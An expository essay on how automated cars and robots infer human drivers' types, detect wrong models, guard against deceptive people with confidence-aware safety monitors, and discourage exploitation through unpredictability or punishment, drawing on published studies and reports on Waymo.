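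But α is a fixed trait, so the robot can misjudge it just as it can misjudge intent. Someone who has learned that a robot gives in whenever she insists will keep insisting, and the robot will estimate a low α for her even if she would readily follow a robot that held its course. The short memory can also mislead the model. If k covers three encounters, then after three completed merges the model ignores months of earlier retreats, while a real driver might think of the merges as exceptions.

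*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) instead models the person's reward as changing at random over time as they learn what the robot can do. In a table-clearing experiment, teams performed significantly better with this model than with policies that assumed people adapt completely to the robot. That assumption would be just as wrong on the road. A car that assumed every driver who refused to yield did so out of habit would also try to merge in front of drivers who really are assertive.

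### What the person thinks the robot thinks

The commuter can learn that the car retreats without knowing why, but the driver who stares straight ahead to look distracted expects the car to draw a conclusion from his behaviour. To model him, the car would have to estimate what he thinks it will infer. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs to others theory of mind. Reasoning about what one person believes another believes is second-order theory of mind.

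Robots can already use a simple form of this to make their own behaviour easier to understand. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a robot that predicts what goal an observer would infer, then acts so that the observer guesses correctly. The robot uses its own model of the observer and needs no further input, but it cannot tell if a real observer reaches a different conclusion.

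Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to infer people's views of a robot from their actions. They had 102 people online move a figure across a grid, past a "robot" that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. They told each participant which of the four behaviors to expect and checked that they had understood. From the participant's moves, the method identified the expected behavior 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Most of its errors were mix-ups between the two behaviors that made the robot safe to pass closely, or between the two that didn't. People's movements therefore showed fairly well whether they considered the robot safe, but not exactly what they expected it to do.

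Brooks and Szafir then had the method infer people's goals and their views of the robot together, as the car needs to do. Joint inference identified the goal no better than a simpler method that treated the robot as a stationary obstacle. The test was easy for the simpler method because people walked towards one of only three possible goals, so by the end both methods were nearly always confident of the right one. In the lane change, by contrast, the driver's expectations of the car can reverse the meaning of a refusal.

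Tracking nested beliefs can help when both sides want the same thing. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a computer learner a secret rule by sorting cards into two bins. The learner tracked what the teacher probably thought it knew, allowing for two common biases: attending to only a few features, and expecting evidence to confirm existing beliefs. When it detected a misunderstanding, it pointed out what it was still unsure about. The 30 participants included in the analysis chose significantly more informative cards for this learner than for one that tracked only the rule.

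The teachers earned a bonus for efficient teaching, so they had no reason to mislead the learner. The learner also had to consider only two biases, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Even so, Callaghan and colleagues used the nested model only to track beliefs, not to plan, because planning with it would have taken too much computation.

### How many levels?

The number of levels a robot should consider depends on how many the person uses. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show this with a person and a robot who set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, but they can't both bring plates in the same round. Every plate is worth 1 to both. Bringing u plates at once loses the robot 0.2u² and the person 0.25u².

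If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot brings two plates in each round and ends up with 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. If she doesn't, it can bring one plate and then stop. A trusting person assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence her, concludes that it finds a second plate too much effort, and brings two herself. The robot then gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. A more sceptical person realises that the robot takes her beliefs into account. If she was already confident that carrying plates is easy for it, a single plate won't change her mind. A robot that mistook her for a trusting person would bring one plate and wait for her while she waited for it. The table would have only one plate, and the robot would get 0.8.

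Level-k models, from game theory, specify how many levels deep an agent reasons about others. A level-0 agent follows a fixed policy, a level-1 agent chooses the best response to level 0, and so on. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a level-2 model of lane changes, in which a driver signals an intention and probes the other driver's preferences. They fitted the model to recordings of human traffic. For lane changes that drivers had to make, its prediction error was up to 20% lower than that of a model without communication. In the fitted model, probing and listening mattered more than signalling, and drivers differed most in the strength of their tendency to probe.

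That suggests that human drivers probe one another and that planners should expect it. But a level-2 car models the other driver as level 1, meaning someone who treats the car as following a fixed policy. A driver who feigns distraction expects the car to interpret his reaction, so he is at level 3 and falls outside the car's model. A level-4 car could account for him, until drivers learned to anticipate that too.

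In practice, the regress may not matter much beyond the first few levels. Brooks and Szafir cite research on competitive games in which players gained from second-order reasoning but gained less from each further level. The same research suggests that people usually reason at the first level and go deeper when they realise that their opponent does. A driver's level could therefore rise with experience of the car, so the car would have to track it too.

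### When the learning rule is wrong

A car can tolerate some errors in its learning rule. In the example with four yields and eight refusals, if the designers had set the chance of catching on at 2% per encounter instead of 20%, the odds would still favour "timid", by about 3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

Getting the direction of learning wrong does more damage. The rule allowed timid drivers to become less yielding but never more yielding. Suppose a timid driver doesn't understand the first eight nudges, then realises that the car is trying to move over and makes room four times. The car would put the odds that she is assertive at 8 to 1, even though only her last four reactions reflected her character. The studies of pedestrians showed that experience can make people more cautious, so a car using a rule that only allows them to become bolder would misread some of them.

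Designers could include more possibilities, but telling them apart takes more data. If the car also had to distinguish a driver who yields to 30% of nudges out of habit from one who yields to 25%, it would need about 470 nudges to reach odds of 20 to 1, more than four times as many as before. Sagheb and colleagues point out that each additional person adds another hidden strategy and another set of rules, and that they don't yet know which simplifications would work for groups.

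Telling two kinds of driver apart isn't worth the effort when it wouldn't change what the car does. If both of those drivers are timid and yield to 80% of real merges, the car would do the same thing next to either one.

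## Can the robot detect a wrong model, or stay safe despite one?

Designers can't list every habit people might pick up from a robot, and each one they add to its model increases the data needed to tell the habits apart. Researchers have therefore tried two other kinds of protection. A robot can track how well its model predicts a person and become more cautious when the predictions fail. It can also plan for the worst the person might do, so that a wrong belief about them doesn't cause a collision.

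### Estimating how far to trust the model

Suppose a drone crossing a room expects a person to walk straight to her goal, but she swerves around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave a drone a way to notice that its predictions have stopped working. Their response model is the softer rule from the 2016 method with one extra number, β:

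P(reaction | situation, type, β) = exp(β × score of that reaction) / sum of exp(β × score) over all possible reactions

Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is. At zero she acts at random, and at very high values she always takes the best action. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. After each reaction, the robot updates its belief about the type and about β together:

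new belief(type, β) ∝ P(reaction | situation, type, β) × old belief(type, β)

They suggest this joint update for cases with a short list of types, such as distracted, cautious and aggressive drivers. In the lane change, a timid driver yields to 80% of nudges if β is 1, 67% if β is 0.5 and 50% if β is 0. An assertive driver yields to 20%, 33% and 50%. A refusal therefore multiplies the odds of "assertive" by 4 when β is 1 and by 2 when β is 0.5, and doesn't change them when β is 0. Halving β here has the same effect as the weaker belief update that Abdulsamad and colleagues derived in 2026, except that here the car chooses the strength of the update based on the person's behaviour.

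To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. One version of the drone estimated β as it flew, and two others kept β fixed at a low or a high value. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When the coffee spill was in the way, the version that estimated β stayed further from people than the other two and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal the drone didn't know about, the estimating version stayed about as far from them as the others did but arrived several seconds earlier.

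The people in these recordings couldn't respond to the simulated drone, and the model assumes that people don't react to the drone. The results therefore show that a robot can notice when its model is missing an obstacle or goal, but they don't cover people who change their behavior because of the robot.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) applied the same idea to a robot arm that learns what people want. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot considered three aims: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right aim. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an aim the robot did not consider,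 the robot had low confidence in all three.

In a second study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When they were correcting something the robot could not represent, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the movement they were teaching than one that treated every push as meaningful (p = .001). The two did equally well when the robot could represent what participants wanted. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes from the robot that estimated its confidence. The published p value for that difference is .0046, but the stated degrees of freedom would give about .02, which is also significant.

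### Why the commuter sets off no alarm

The demonstration study also contains a failure. When participants started from a different position, with the arm's start and end points unchanged, some who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. The robot concluded, with high confidence, that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues call this kind of error perhaps their biggest limitation. Even when the list lacks the right answer, something on it can fit a person's behavior fairly well, and the robot then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise.

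This is the commuter's situation. Suppose the car has a third hypothesis, "reacts at random", under which a driver yields to half of all nudges. The commuter yields to three nudges out of ten. The probability of that sequence is 0.2³ × 0.8⁷ = 0.0017 for an assertive driver and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 for a random one, so the evidence favors "assertive" by about 1.7 to 1. If all three hypotheses started out equally likely, the car now puts "assertive" at 63%, "random" at 37% and "timid" at 0.2%.

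That is better than the 99.6% it had before, but the improvement doesn't last. Each further nudge adds an average of 0.08 bits in favour of "assertive" over "random", so after about 55 nudges the odds reach 20 to 1. Letting the car choose values of β between 0 and 1 makes things worse. At β = 0.61, the model predicts that an assertive driver yields to exactly 30% of nudges. The commuter then perfectly matches the model of a slightly erratic assertive driver, so the car has no mismatch to detect.

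The random hypothesis fits best only for drivers who yield to between about 34% and 66% of nudges. A timid driver who had come to yield only 45% of the time out of habit would eventually set off the alarm. The attentive driver who ignores 80% of nudges would not, because the model predicts exactly that for a distracted driver. Someone who refuses 80% of nudges to seem assertive also fits a listed type perfectly. The check can therefore detect people who fit no type on the list, but it misses those who fit the wrong one.

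An alarm would not be enough for the car to choose the right action either. If the car became certain that the commuter reacts at random, it would estimate a 50% chance that she makes room, when the real chance is 80%. At 50%, merging exactly breaks even with the payoffs used earlier.

Bobu and colleagues add that their method can't tell whether the right aim is missing from the robot's list or the robot has the wrong rule for how people act on their aims. In the commuter's case the rule is wrong, since "timid" is on the car's list. They recommend collecting more varied data, which would work in the lane change. Suppose the car also attempted five real merges and she made room for four. No fixed type would explain her reactions to both the nudges and the merges. "Reacts at random" would then be favored over "assertive" by 14 to 1 and over "timid" by 57 to 1. But a car that already believes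 she is assertive has no reason to attempt those merges.

### Testing one type at a time

A belief over types only ranks them against one another. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) therefore tests whether a single model of a person's behaviour could be correct, without comparing it with others. At every step, the algorithm records the person's action and samples actions from the model. It scores how well each sequence of actions agrees with the model's predictions, and uses the sampled sequences to estimate how much the score varies by chance. If the person's score would be very unusual under the model, the algorithm rejects the model. The robot can then build a new model or fall back on a default such as its maximin strategy.

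The method allows predictions to change from step to step, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report that it was accurate and needed little computation. However, a simple version can miss a wrong model of the commuter. Suppose the commuter yields to three of ten nudges. A timid driver new to the car would yield that rarely less than 0.1% of the time, so the car can reject "timid". An assertive driver would yield three times or more about 32% of the time, so the car can't reject "assertive". It would need roughly 110 nudges for an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 5% level. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their test is passive and that not probing the model can be a drawback.

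### Looking for change over time

The checks so far test whether a type predicts how often someone yields. If a person learned the robot's habits while it was recording her reactions, their order contains more evidence.

Suppose the commuter yields at the first four encounters and refuses at the next eight. If her yielding rate had never changed, all 495 possible orders of four yields and eight refusals would be equally likely, so the chance that all four yields come first would be 1 in 495, or about 0.2%. The car can calculate this without knowing how often timid or assertive drivers yield, so errors in its estimates of those rates don't affect the check.

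Real sequences are less clear-cut. If she yields to eight of the first ten nudges and three of the next ten, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. A car that ran this check after every encounter would raise false alarms more often than that, because it would have many chances to find an unusual run, so it would need a stricter threshold.

Discounting old evidence is simpler but serves a different purpose. Fisac and colleagues let the belief about β drift back towards an even spread between observations, so that the drone quickly detects changes in someone's behaviour. In the lane change, discounting would make the car conclude sooner that the driver is "assertive". This helps only if the car also treats the change in behaviour as a warning, for instance by not using recent reactions to nudges as evidence about merges.

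The car can't identify the cause from the trend alone, because traffic may also have changed. It would still need the tests described earlier, such as pausing the nudges for a month. The check would also find no trend if she learned her habit from other cars running the same software, because this car would see a steady 30% from the first day.

A company with many cars could look for that case by comparing the cars' classifications with recordings of human traffic. Suppose half the drivers in a city are timid, and all of them have learned that the cars retreat. With ten nudges per driver, the cars would classify about 91% of drivers as assertive. If the recordings suggest that only half are, either the city's drivers differ from those in the recordings or the response model no longer fits. The comparison can't identify which drivers the cars have misjudged, but it can reveal an error even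 when the model appears to fit every individual driver's record.

### Confidence inside a safety monitor

A robot's wrong belief about another driver matters less if it can't cause a crash. Some robots have a safety monitor, which leaves the planner in control until a collision is about to become unavoidable and then takes over. The standard way to design one, backward reachability analysis, starts from every possible collision and works backward to find all the situations in which the robot could not escape if the other driver did the worst thing physically possible. This keeps the robot safe, but the monitor interrupts the planner constantly.

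*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety monitor for a car that ignores human actions that are very unlikely under the model. The car estimates β together with the driver's role, which is either a follower, who adjusts to the car's plan, or a leader, who expects the car to adjust. When the model fits well, it rules out many actions, so the monitor rarely intervenes. When it fits badly, β falls, almost any action looks possible, and the monitor guards against everything again.

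They simulated 20 encounters for each kind of driver in each setting. The override rate measures how much of the time the monitor took control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, confidence-aware | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Behaves as modelled, with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
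| Distracted, ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these runs ended in a collision, though with 20 encounters each, a true collision rate as high as 14% could produce the same result. When the researchers removed the confidence estimate, so that the monitor relied completely on the model, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters at the roundabout. When they kept the estimate but used a model in which people ignore the car, the monitor intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor, even when the driver was trying to cooperate.

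Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The worst-case monitor would have flagged significantly more of them as unsafe than the confidence-aware one. The confidence-aware monitor still flagged some ordinary human driving, so it was more cautious than people are with each other.

The leader role describes the commuter better than "assertive" does because it means only that she expects the car to give way, whether or not she is a pushy person. But the model doesn't represent how she came to expect this, so it can't predict that she would stop leading if the car stopped giving way.

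### A person who may be trying to deceive

Most safety monitors hold the robot's current belief fixed while they look ahead. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the belief in the look-ahead. The game's state combines the physical positions of the robot and the person with the probabilities the robot assigns to each type. The robot can then work out how the person's next move would change its belief, and how soon it would notice a dangerous move.

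In their main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or riding a Segway. Each type comes with a set of movements it can make. The robot doesn't guard against every type at every moment:

movements to guard against = all movements available to any type whose current probability is at least ε

The robot stops guarding against a type when that type's probability falls below the threshold ε, and starts again as soon as the probability rises back to ε. This relies on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which assumes that before a person does something only a Segway rider could do, the robot will already have enough evidence to give "Segway rider" a probability of at least ε. If ε is zero, the robot guards against every type all the time.

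Within those limits, the person may do whatever is worst for the robot, including acting so as to keep it uncertain and exploiting the uncertainty later. The robot looks for actions that are safe even then:

value now = min{ margin from failure, max{ progress margin, max over robot's actions of min over allowed human actions of value next } }

The progress margin becomes zero or positive once the robot reaches its target. The minimum over human actions also covers disturbances and measurement errors. Wherever the value is zero or more, the robot has a strategy that reaches the target without a collision, as long as the person behaves as the inference hypothesis assumes. Because the belief is part of the state, the robot also probes when probing would keep it safer. In one simulation, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider to hide which she was.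 When the car steered left, she moved to intercept it, which revealed that she was a pedestrian, and the car passed in front of her.

Hu and colleagues compared four strategies in 1,000 simulated crossings, using a simplified version of this example that they could solve numerically. The first strategy plans only for the most likely type. Contingency planning drops unlikely types and guards against those that remain. The robust strategy guards against every type throughout. In the first row of the table, the simulated people kept to the inference hypothesis with ε at 20%. In the second row, they broke it by acting as types the robot considered as little as 5% likely. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean time to complete the crossing.

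| | Likeliest type only | Contingency planning | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person keeps to the assumption | 11%, 4.49 s | 3.1%, 5.2 s | 0%, 6.27 s | 0%, 4.73 s |
| Person breaks the assumption | 16.4%, 4.54 s | 3.7%, 5.13 s | 0%, 6.26 s | 3.3%, 4.81 s |

When the assumption held, the new strategy was as safe as the robust one and about a quarter faster. When people violated it, the new strategy failed in 33 of 1,000 crossings and contingency planning failed in 37, a difference too small to show that either is safer. The robust strategy never failed, but it took about a second and a half longer per crossing.

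The full version of the example was too large to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained the strategies with reinforcement learning, which removes the theoretical guarantee. They ran 1,000 scenarios against each of four simulated people. The table gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that failed or timed out after 10 seconds.

| Simulated person | Likeliest type only | Contingency planning | Robust | Deception Game |
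|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives within the assumption | 40.7%, 40.7% | 31.2%, 39.5% | 22.3%, 84.6% | 5.7%, 5.9% |
| Deceives and breaks the assumption | 62.5%, 62.5% | 51.3%, 53.6% | 8.1%, 84.4% | 36.4%, 36.4% |
| Tries to cause a crash, ignoring the car's belief | 5.2%, 5.2% | 1.5%, 2.3% | 7.4%, 81.2% | 1%, 1.5% |
| Walks to a goal, with some noise | 10.3%, 10.3% | 6%, 14.5% | 5.2%, 54.5% | 0.5%, 0.7% |

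Against a deceiver who broke the assumption, the new strategy failed in more than a third of runs. The robust strategy failed in 8.1% but hardly ever got across. Against someone walking to a goal, probably the closest of the four to an ordinary pedestrian, the new strategy failed five times in 1,000. None of these tests involved real people, so they don't measure how often a person would break the assumption or try to deceive.

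Hu and colleagues also trained a car that takes its predictions from a neural network built for real traffic. In their simulations, another driver could quickly shift those predictions a great deal with small changes in his driving. They tested this at one intersection with targets they set by hand, but the result suggests that a robot's predictions can be manipulated even without a predefined list of types.

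### What the threshold means for the lane change

In the road-crossing example, a person's type partly reflects physical limits. A pedestrian can't move as fast as a Segway, so some deceptions are impossible. But timid and assertive drivers can make the same movements. If the designers allow both types every movement, ruling out one type doesn't rule out any movements, and the method becomes as cautious as the robust strategy. To make it less cautious, they have to assume that timid drivers won't do certain things.

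Suppose the car's design assumes that a timid driver never speeds up to close a gap. The car starts from even odds and uses the earlier response rates. An assertive driver deliberately yields to two nudges, which lowers the car's estimate of the probability that he is assertive to 5.9%. If ε is 20%, the car then stops considering the assertive type and no longer guards against acceleration. If ε is 5%, this happens only after he yields a third time, which lowers the estimate to 1.5%. If he then speeds up while the car is moving over, he violates the inference hypothesis, and the car has no safety guarantee for that manoeuvre.

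A lower threshold makes this trick take longer, but it also makes the car guard against unlikely types for longer with everyone else. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating a suitable value by checking the inference on a large dataset. But if the people in the dataset had no reason to mislead the car, the threshold will be too high for people who do.

### Safe, but wrong or taken advantage of

None of these guarantees ensures that the robot's belief about a person is correct. After ten nudges, the car assigns a 0.4% probability to the commuter being timid, so it excludes that type and guards against an assertive driver who might accelerate. This keeps the car safe, because she only does things an assertive driver could do, but it never merges. The monitor doesn't intervene because nothing dangerous happens.

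*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) calls a set of assumed types critical if a planner that uses them could end up cycling forever through the same group of situations. The planner believes it is choosing the right actions, but it would need different ones to complete its task. A car that nudges, retreats and concludes each time that nudging was sensible is in much the same position.

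People can also exploit a robot's caution. Dragan describes cars that treat people as obstacles to avoid, and so get stuck at four-way stops or never manage to merge onto a highway. The robust strategy has the same problem in simulation, where some runs time out. In one run, the person walked to the middle of the road, where she was hardest to get past, and the car stopped. A deceiver trying to delay the car would have succeeded, although the run does not count as a safety failure.

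Confidence-aware monitors reduce this problem with people who behave as the model predicts, but they reward people who don't. In the roundabout simulations by Tian and colleagues, the monitor took control almost nine times as often with the distracted driver as with the one who behaved as modelled. A driver who noticed that the car gives more room to people it can't predict could drive a little erratically whenever he wanted more room. The car would correctly detect that its model fits him badly and correctly keep its distance, which would encourage him to do it again.

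## Can a robot probe in ways that are not worth exploiting?

The remedies so far change what the car infers from a driver's reaction, but a designer can also change what the driver gains by reacting that way. A driver benefits from posing as assertive if she loses less by refusing to yield than she gains in later encounters from the car's mistaken belief that she is assertive. The car can therefore discourage posing by making her lose more with each refusal or gain less from its mistake. The same approach applies to a driver who pulls in front of cautious cars without caring what they infer, except that his gain is immediate.

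### A car that is hard to predict

A timid driver who has seen the car retreat many times loses only about 0.5 with each refusal, so one later encounter more than makes up for it. Suppose the car now completes three in ten of the merges she refuses, choosing only those with enough room to be safe, and she loses 10 each time because she has to brake hard. She then loses an average of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.35 per refusal. If the car also merges in three out of ten later encounters with drivers it classifies as assertive, each of those encounters is worth only 0.7 to her, and she would need five to come out ahead.

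In their 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of making their leader-follower car less predictable. The simplest adds a random error to each planned movement, limited so that it is unlikely to cause something like a collision. The second rewards the car for varying its path:

objective = driving reward + λ × entropy of the path

λ sets the weight given to variety. The entropy takes too long to compute while driving, so the car instead uses the logarithm of the distance between its planned path and the most similar path it has already driven.

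The third is the bonus that the drone in the earlier experiment earned for keeping people unsure of its aims. For the car, the aim in question is whether it really wants to avoid a collision:

objective = driving reward + λ × entropy of the driver's belief at the next encounter

The car assumes that the driver updates her belief about its goals much as it updates its own beliefs, giving more weight to goals that would make the car's past behaviour sensible. After ten retreats, she is nearly certain that the car will avoid her. An eleventh retreat would leave her nearly certain and earn almost no bonus, while holding its course would make her doubt that it will avoid her.

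Sagheb and colleagues tested these cars on five simulated drivers. Two imitated the people in their earlier driving study, one based on the first four encounters and one on the last four. The third always chose the best response to the car's plan. The fourth expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three encounters, and the fifth inferred whether the car would get out of the way. Over 100 encounters per pairing, the car that kept drivers uncertain slowed all five significantly more than the original car or the one with random errors.

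Surprise can't explain all of that advantage. The driver who gives the best reply to the car's plan knows the plan and remembers nothing, so he can't be surprised, but the car with the bonus slowed him more too. The bonus may simply have made the car drive more obstructively. The two imitators had learned from people who faced the predictable car, so they can't show how people would adapt to an unpredictable one. The drone experiment is better evidence of that, because real people met the unpredictable drone repeatedly.

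Occasional merges would also give the car some of the evidence it lacks about the commuter. If three in ten of its tests were merges, the evidence would still favour "assertive", but by only 0.2 bits per test instead of 0.8.

### What unpredictability costs a helpful driver

Sagheb and colleagues note that designers typically want robots to reveal their intentions, while they propose the opposite. This is a problem for a driver who is happy to let the car in, because when it starts to move over, she needs to know whether it will keep coming. But a driver who is tempted to refuse has to be unsure at that moment, or the threat doesn't work. The car can't treat the two differently, because it nudges to find out which of them it has met. An indicator that truthfully showed whether the car was going to merge would help the first driver, but it would also tell the second which nudges he could ignore.

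The drone study measured how long the drone spent reversing, but it didn't measure whether people found the drone unpleasant to share a room with. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked drivers how they felt about cars whose intentions were more or less clear. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City drove in virtual reality through intersections without traffic lights, where an automated car arrived at about the same time as they did.

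The automated car behaved in one of three ways. The responsive version used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to go. If the result was no, the car kept slowing down and ran the network again. The always-yield version slowed to a crawl, held that speed until the edge of the intersection, then drove on. The never-yield version went straight through.

Drivers reported significantly more hesitation with the always-yield car than with the other two. One compared it to people who inch forward at an intersection and make others uncomfortable because their intention is unclear. Another remembered stopping opposite Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco and waiting up to 30 seconds while neither car moved. The never-yield car caused no more hesitation than the responsive one, and a participant said its firm decision made it easy to know what to do. So a car that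 yields unclearly can waste a helpful driver's time.

### Yielding that depends on the other driver

The responsive car did best overall. Drivers found it significantly more relaxing and less stressful than both alternatives, and rated the never-yield car the most stressful. Of the 34 people who commented on the never-yield car, 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless.

These ratings measure drivers' experience, not whether drivers took advantage of the cars. The simulator recorded steering and pedal use, but Yang and colleagues left that analysis for a separate publication. Even with that analysis, the study would be a poor test of exploitation because drivers had little chance to learn which car would give way. Each driver met each version only four times, in random order, and all three versions looked the same.

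If an automated car responds as human drivers do, a pushy driver should gain about as much by pushing it as by pushing a human. That removes the special reason to target automated cars, but he can still gain by pushing. He can also mislead the car, because it decides by watching how he moves. If he speeds up early to look determined and the car gives way, he benefits within seconds.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

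A company can also make its cars yield less often, as Waymo has said it did. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) cited a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. In December, Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quoted Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive".

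In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other go first every time. Now, Bindley said, a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to go. A 2026 Los Angeles Times column describes riding in one that nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, annoying the drivers around it.

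Ludwick explained the change by saying that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without it. He did not say that drivers had been exploiting the cars. The comparison to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of is Bindley's.

Excessive caution can do harm without anyone exploiting it. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways but entered one because of a routing error and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

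Whatever the motive, the change should give drivers less reason to push ahead of a Waymo at a four-way stop, because they can no longer count on it to wait. None of these reports compares how often people cut in before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A man Bindley interviewed had just passed the front of a Waymo at a crosswalk when it started to accelerate, and he immediately thought the company had changed the programming. He revised his idea of how these cars behave after one surprise. If many people do the same, a response model fitted to their reactions to the earlier, more polite cars will be out of date after the software update. A pedestrian who used to step out confidently may now wait, and a car using the old model would classify her as timid.

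### Punishing drivers who push in

In repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for a punishment that costs the car as little as possible. Their car chooses the policy that is best for itself among those that hold the driver's payoff to a cap, θ:

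maximise the car's payoff, subject to: the driver's payoff, when she responds as well as she can, is at most θ

The algorithm finds it by building a tree of every possible sequence of moves and working backwards from the ends. At each position it keeps the pairs of payoffs, one for the car and one for the driver, that the car could bring about by committing to a policy. Where the car moves, it can take any branch or choose between two at random, so payoff pairs between those of the two branches are also available. Where the driver moves, a branch counts only if it gives her at least as much as she would get from the alternatives if the car made them as unattractive as possible. At the start of the tree, the car picks the pair that is best for itself among those that give the driver no more than θ. Without this cap, the result is the ordinary leader-follower solution.

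The researchers tested this on a one-lane bridge, with an automated car approaching from one end and a car driven by an online participant from the other. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way. In the simplified version used for planning, a person earns about 12 cents for crossing first and about 10 for waiting for the automated car. The researchers set the cap at 2 cents, so the automated car sat on the bridge, blocking it for 18 seconds.

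The car respected the right of way until the person forced it off the bridge. It punished them in the next round, then went back to cooperating if they behaved. Pushing in gained the person about 2 cents and lost them 8 to 10 in the following round. On those figures, any cap below 8 cents would have made pushing in unprofitable. Insisting on going first in the next round would not be enough, since that costs the person 2 cents if the turn was theirs and nothing otherwise.

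In the control group the car never punished anyone, and all 16 people who pushed in once did it again during the 20 rounds. With the punishing car, 17 of 31 did (p = 0.0016), so punishment reduced repeat attempts but did not eliminate them. In the control group, 32% described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% of those who faced the punishing car. The control group mostly knew they were being unfair and carried on, much like the people who felt little guilt about exploiting an AI partner in the games run by Karpus and colleagues. The punishing car did not seem to lose much goodwill, because 85% still called its behaviour fair.

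The car also honked when someone pushed in and throughout the punishment round, so the experiment can't separate the horn's effect from the delay's. Cooper and colleagues had noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand what the car was reacting to. A driver stuck behind a slow robotaxi would also have trouble telling what it was reacting to.

### May a real car punish anyone?

Cooper and colleagues leave open how punishment would fit with the safety features of a real car. A car that punishes someone by blocking the road for 18 seconds also delays its own passengers and everyone queuing behind the offender. Ludwick told Bindley that a car shouldn't obstruct traffic, and gave that as a reason for Waymos to cross a double yellow line around a stopped truck. Deliberate blocking would be hard to reconcile with that view.

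Punishing people in the next round also works only if the robot meets them again, so a driver who pulls in front of a robotaxi just once goes unpunished. A company could have all its cars share records of number plates, but then it would be tracking people across a city to retaliate against them.

The bridge also had a clear rule about whose turn it was. In a lane change, the driver already in the lane normally has priority, so she is allowed to hold her speed. A car that punished drivers for not letting it in would be penalising lawful driving. It might also wrongly infer that a commuter who holds her speed out of habit is trying to take advantage, and punish her for it.

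Some milder responses avoid most of this. A car can take its own turn promptly when it has the right of way, and it can stop leaving extra room for people who cut in. It can do both without recording who did what, and if it treats everyone this way, no one has a reason to look assertive.

### Questions that reward honest answers

A robot that asks questions has more control than a car on a road, because it can decide what each answer leads to. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, study an experimenter who chooses each question based on the previous answers, as a probing robot does. In economics experiments, people usually receive one of the options they chose, so someone who understands the procedure can give false answers early on to get better options later.

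One of their examples, about choices between a lottery and sums of money, works the same way for a household robot. Suppose the robot wants to know the longest a resident would wait for fresh coffee rather than have instant coffee now. It considers waits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 minutes. Her true limit is 25 minutes. Fresh coffee is worth one point to her for each minute the wait is below that limit, and instant coffee is worth zero. The robot asks three questions, halving the remaining range each time, then picks one of the three at random and serves what she chose.

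| | First question | Second question | Third question | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 minutes: fresh (5) | 30 minutes: instant (0) | 25 minutes: fresh (0) | 1.7 |
| Pretends her limit is 15 | 20 minutes: instant (0) | 10 minutes: fresh (15) | 15 minutes: fresh (10) | 8.3 |

She turns down coffee she would gladly have waited for, so the robot offers her coffee that comes sooner. She does five times as well, and the robot underestimates by ten minutes how long she is willing to wait.

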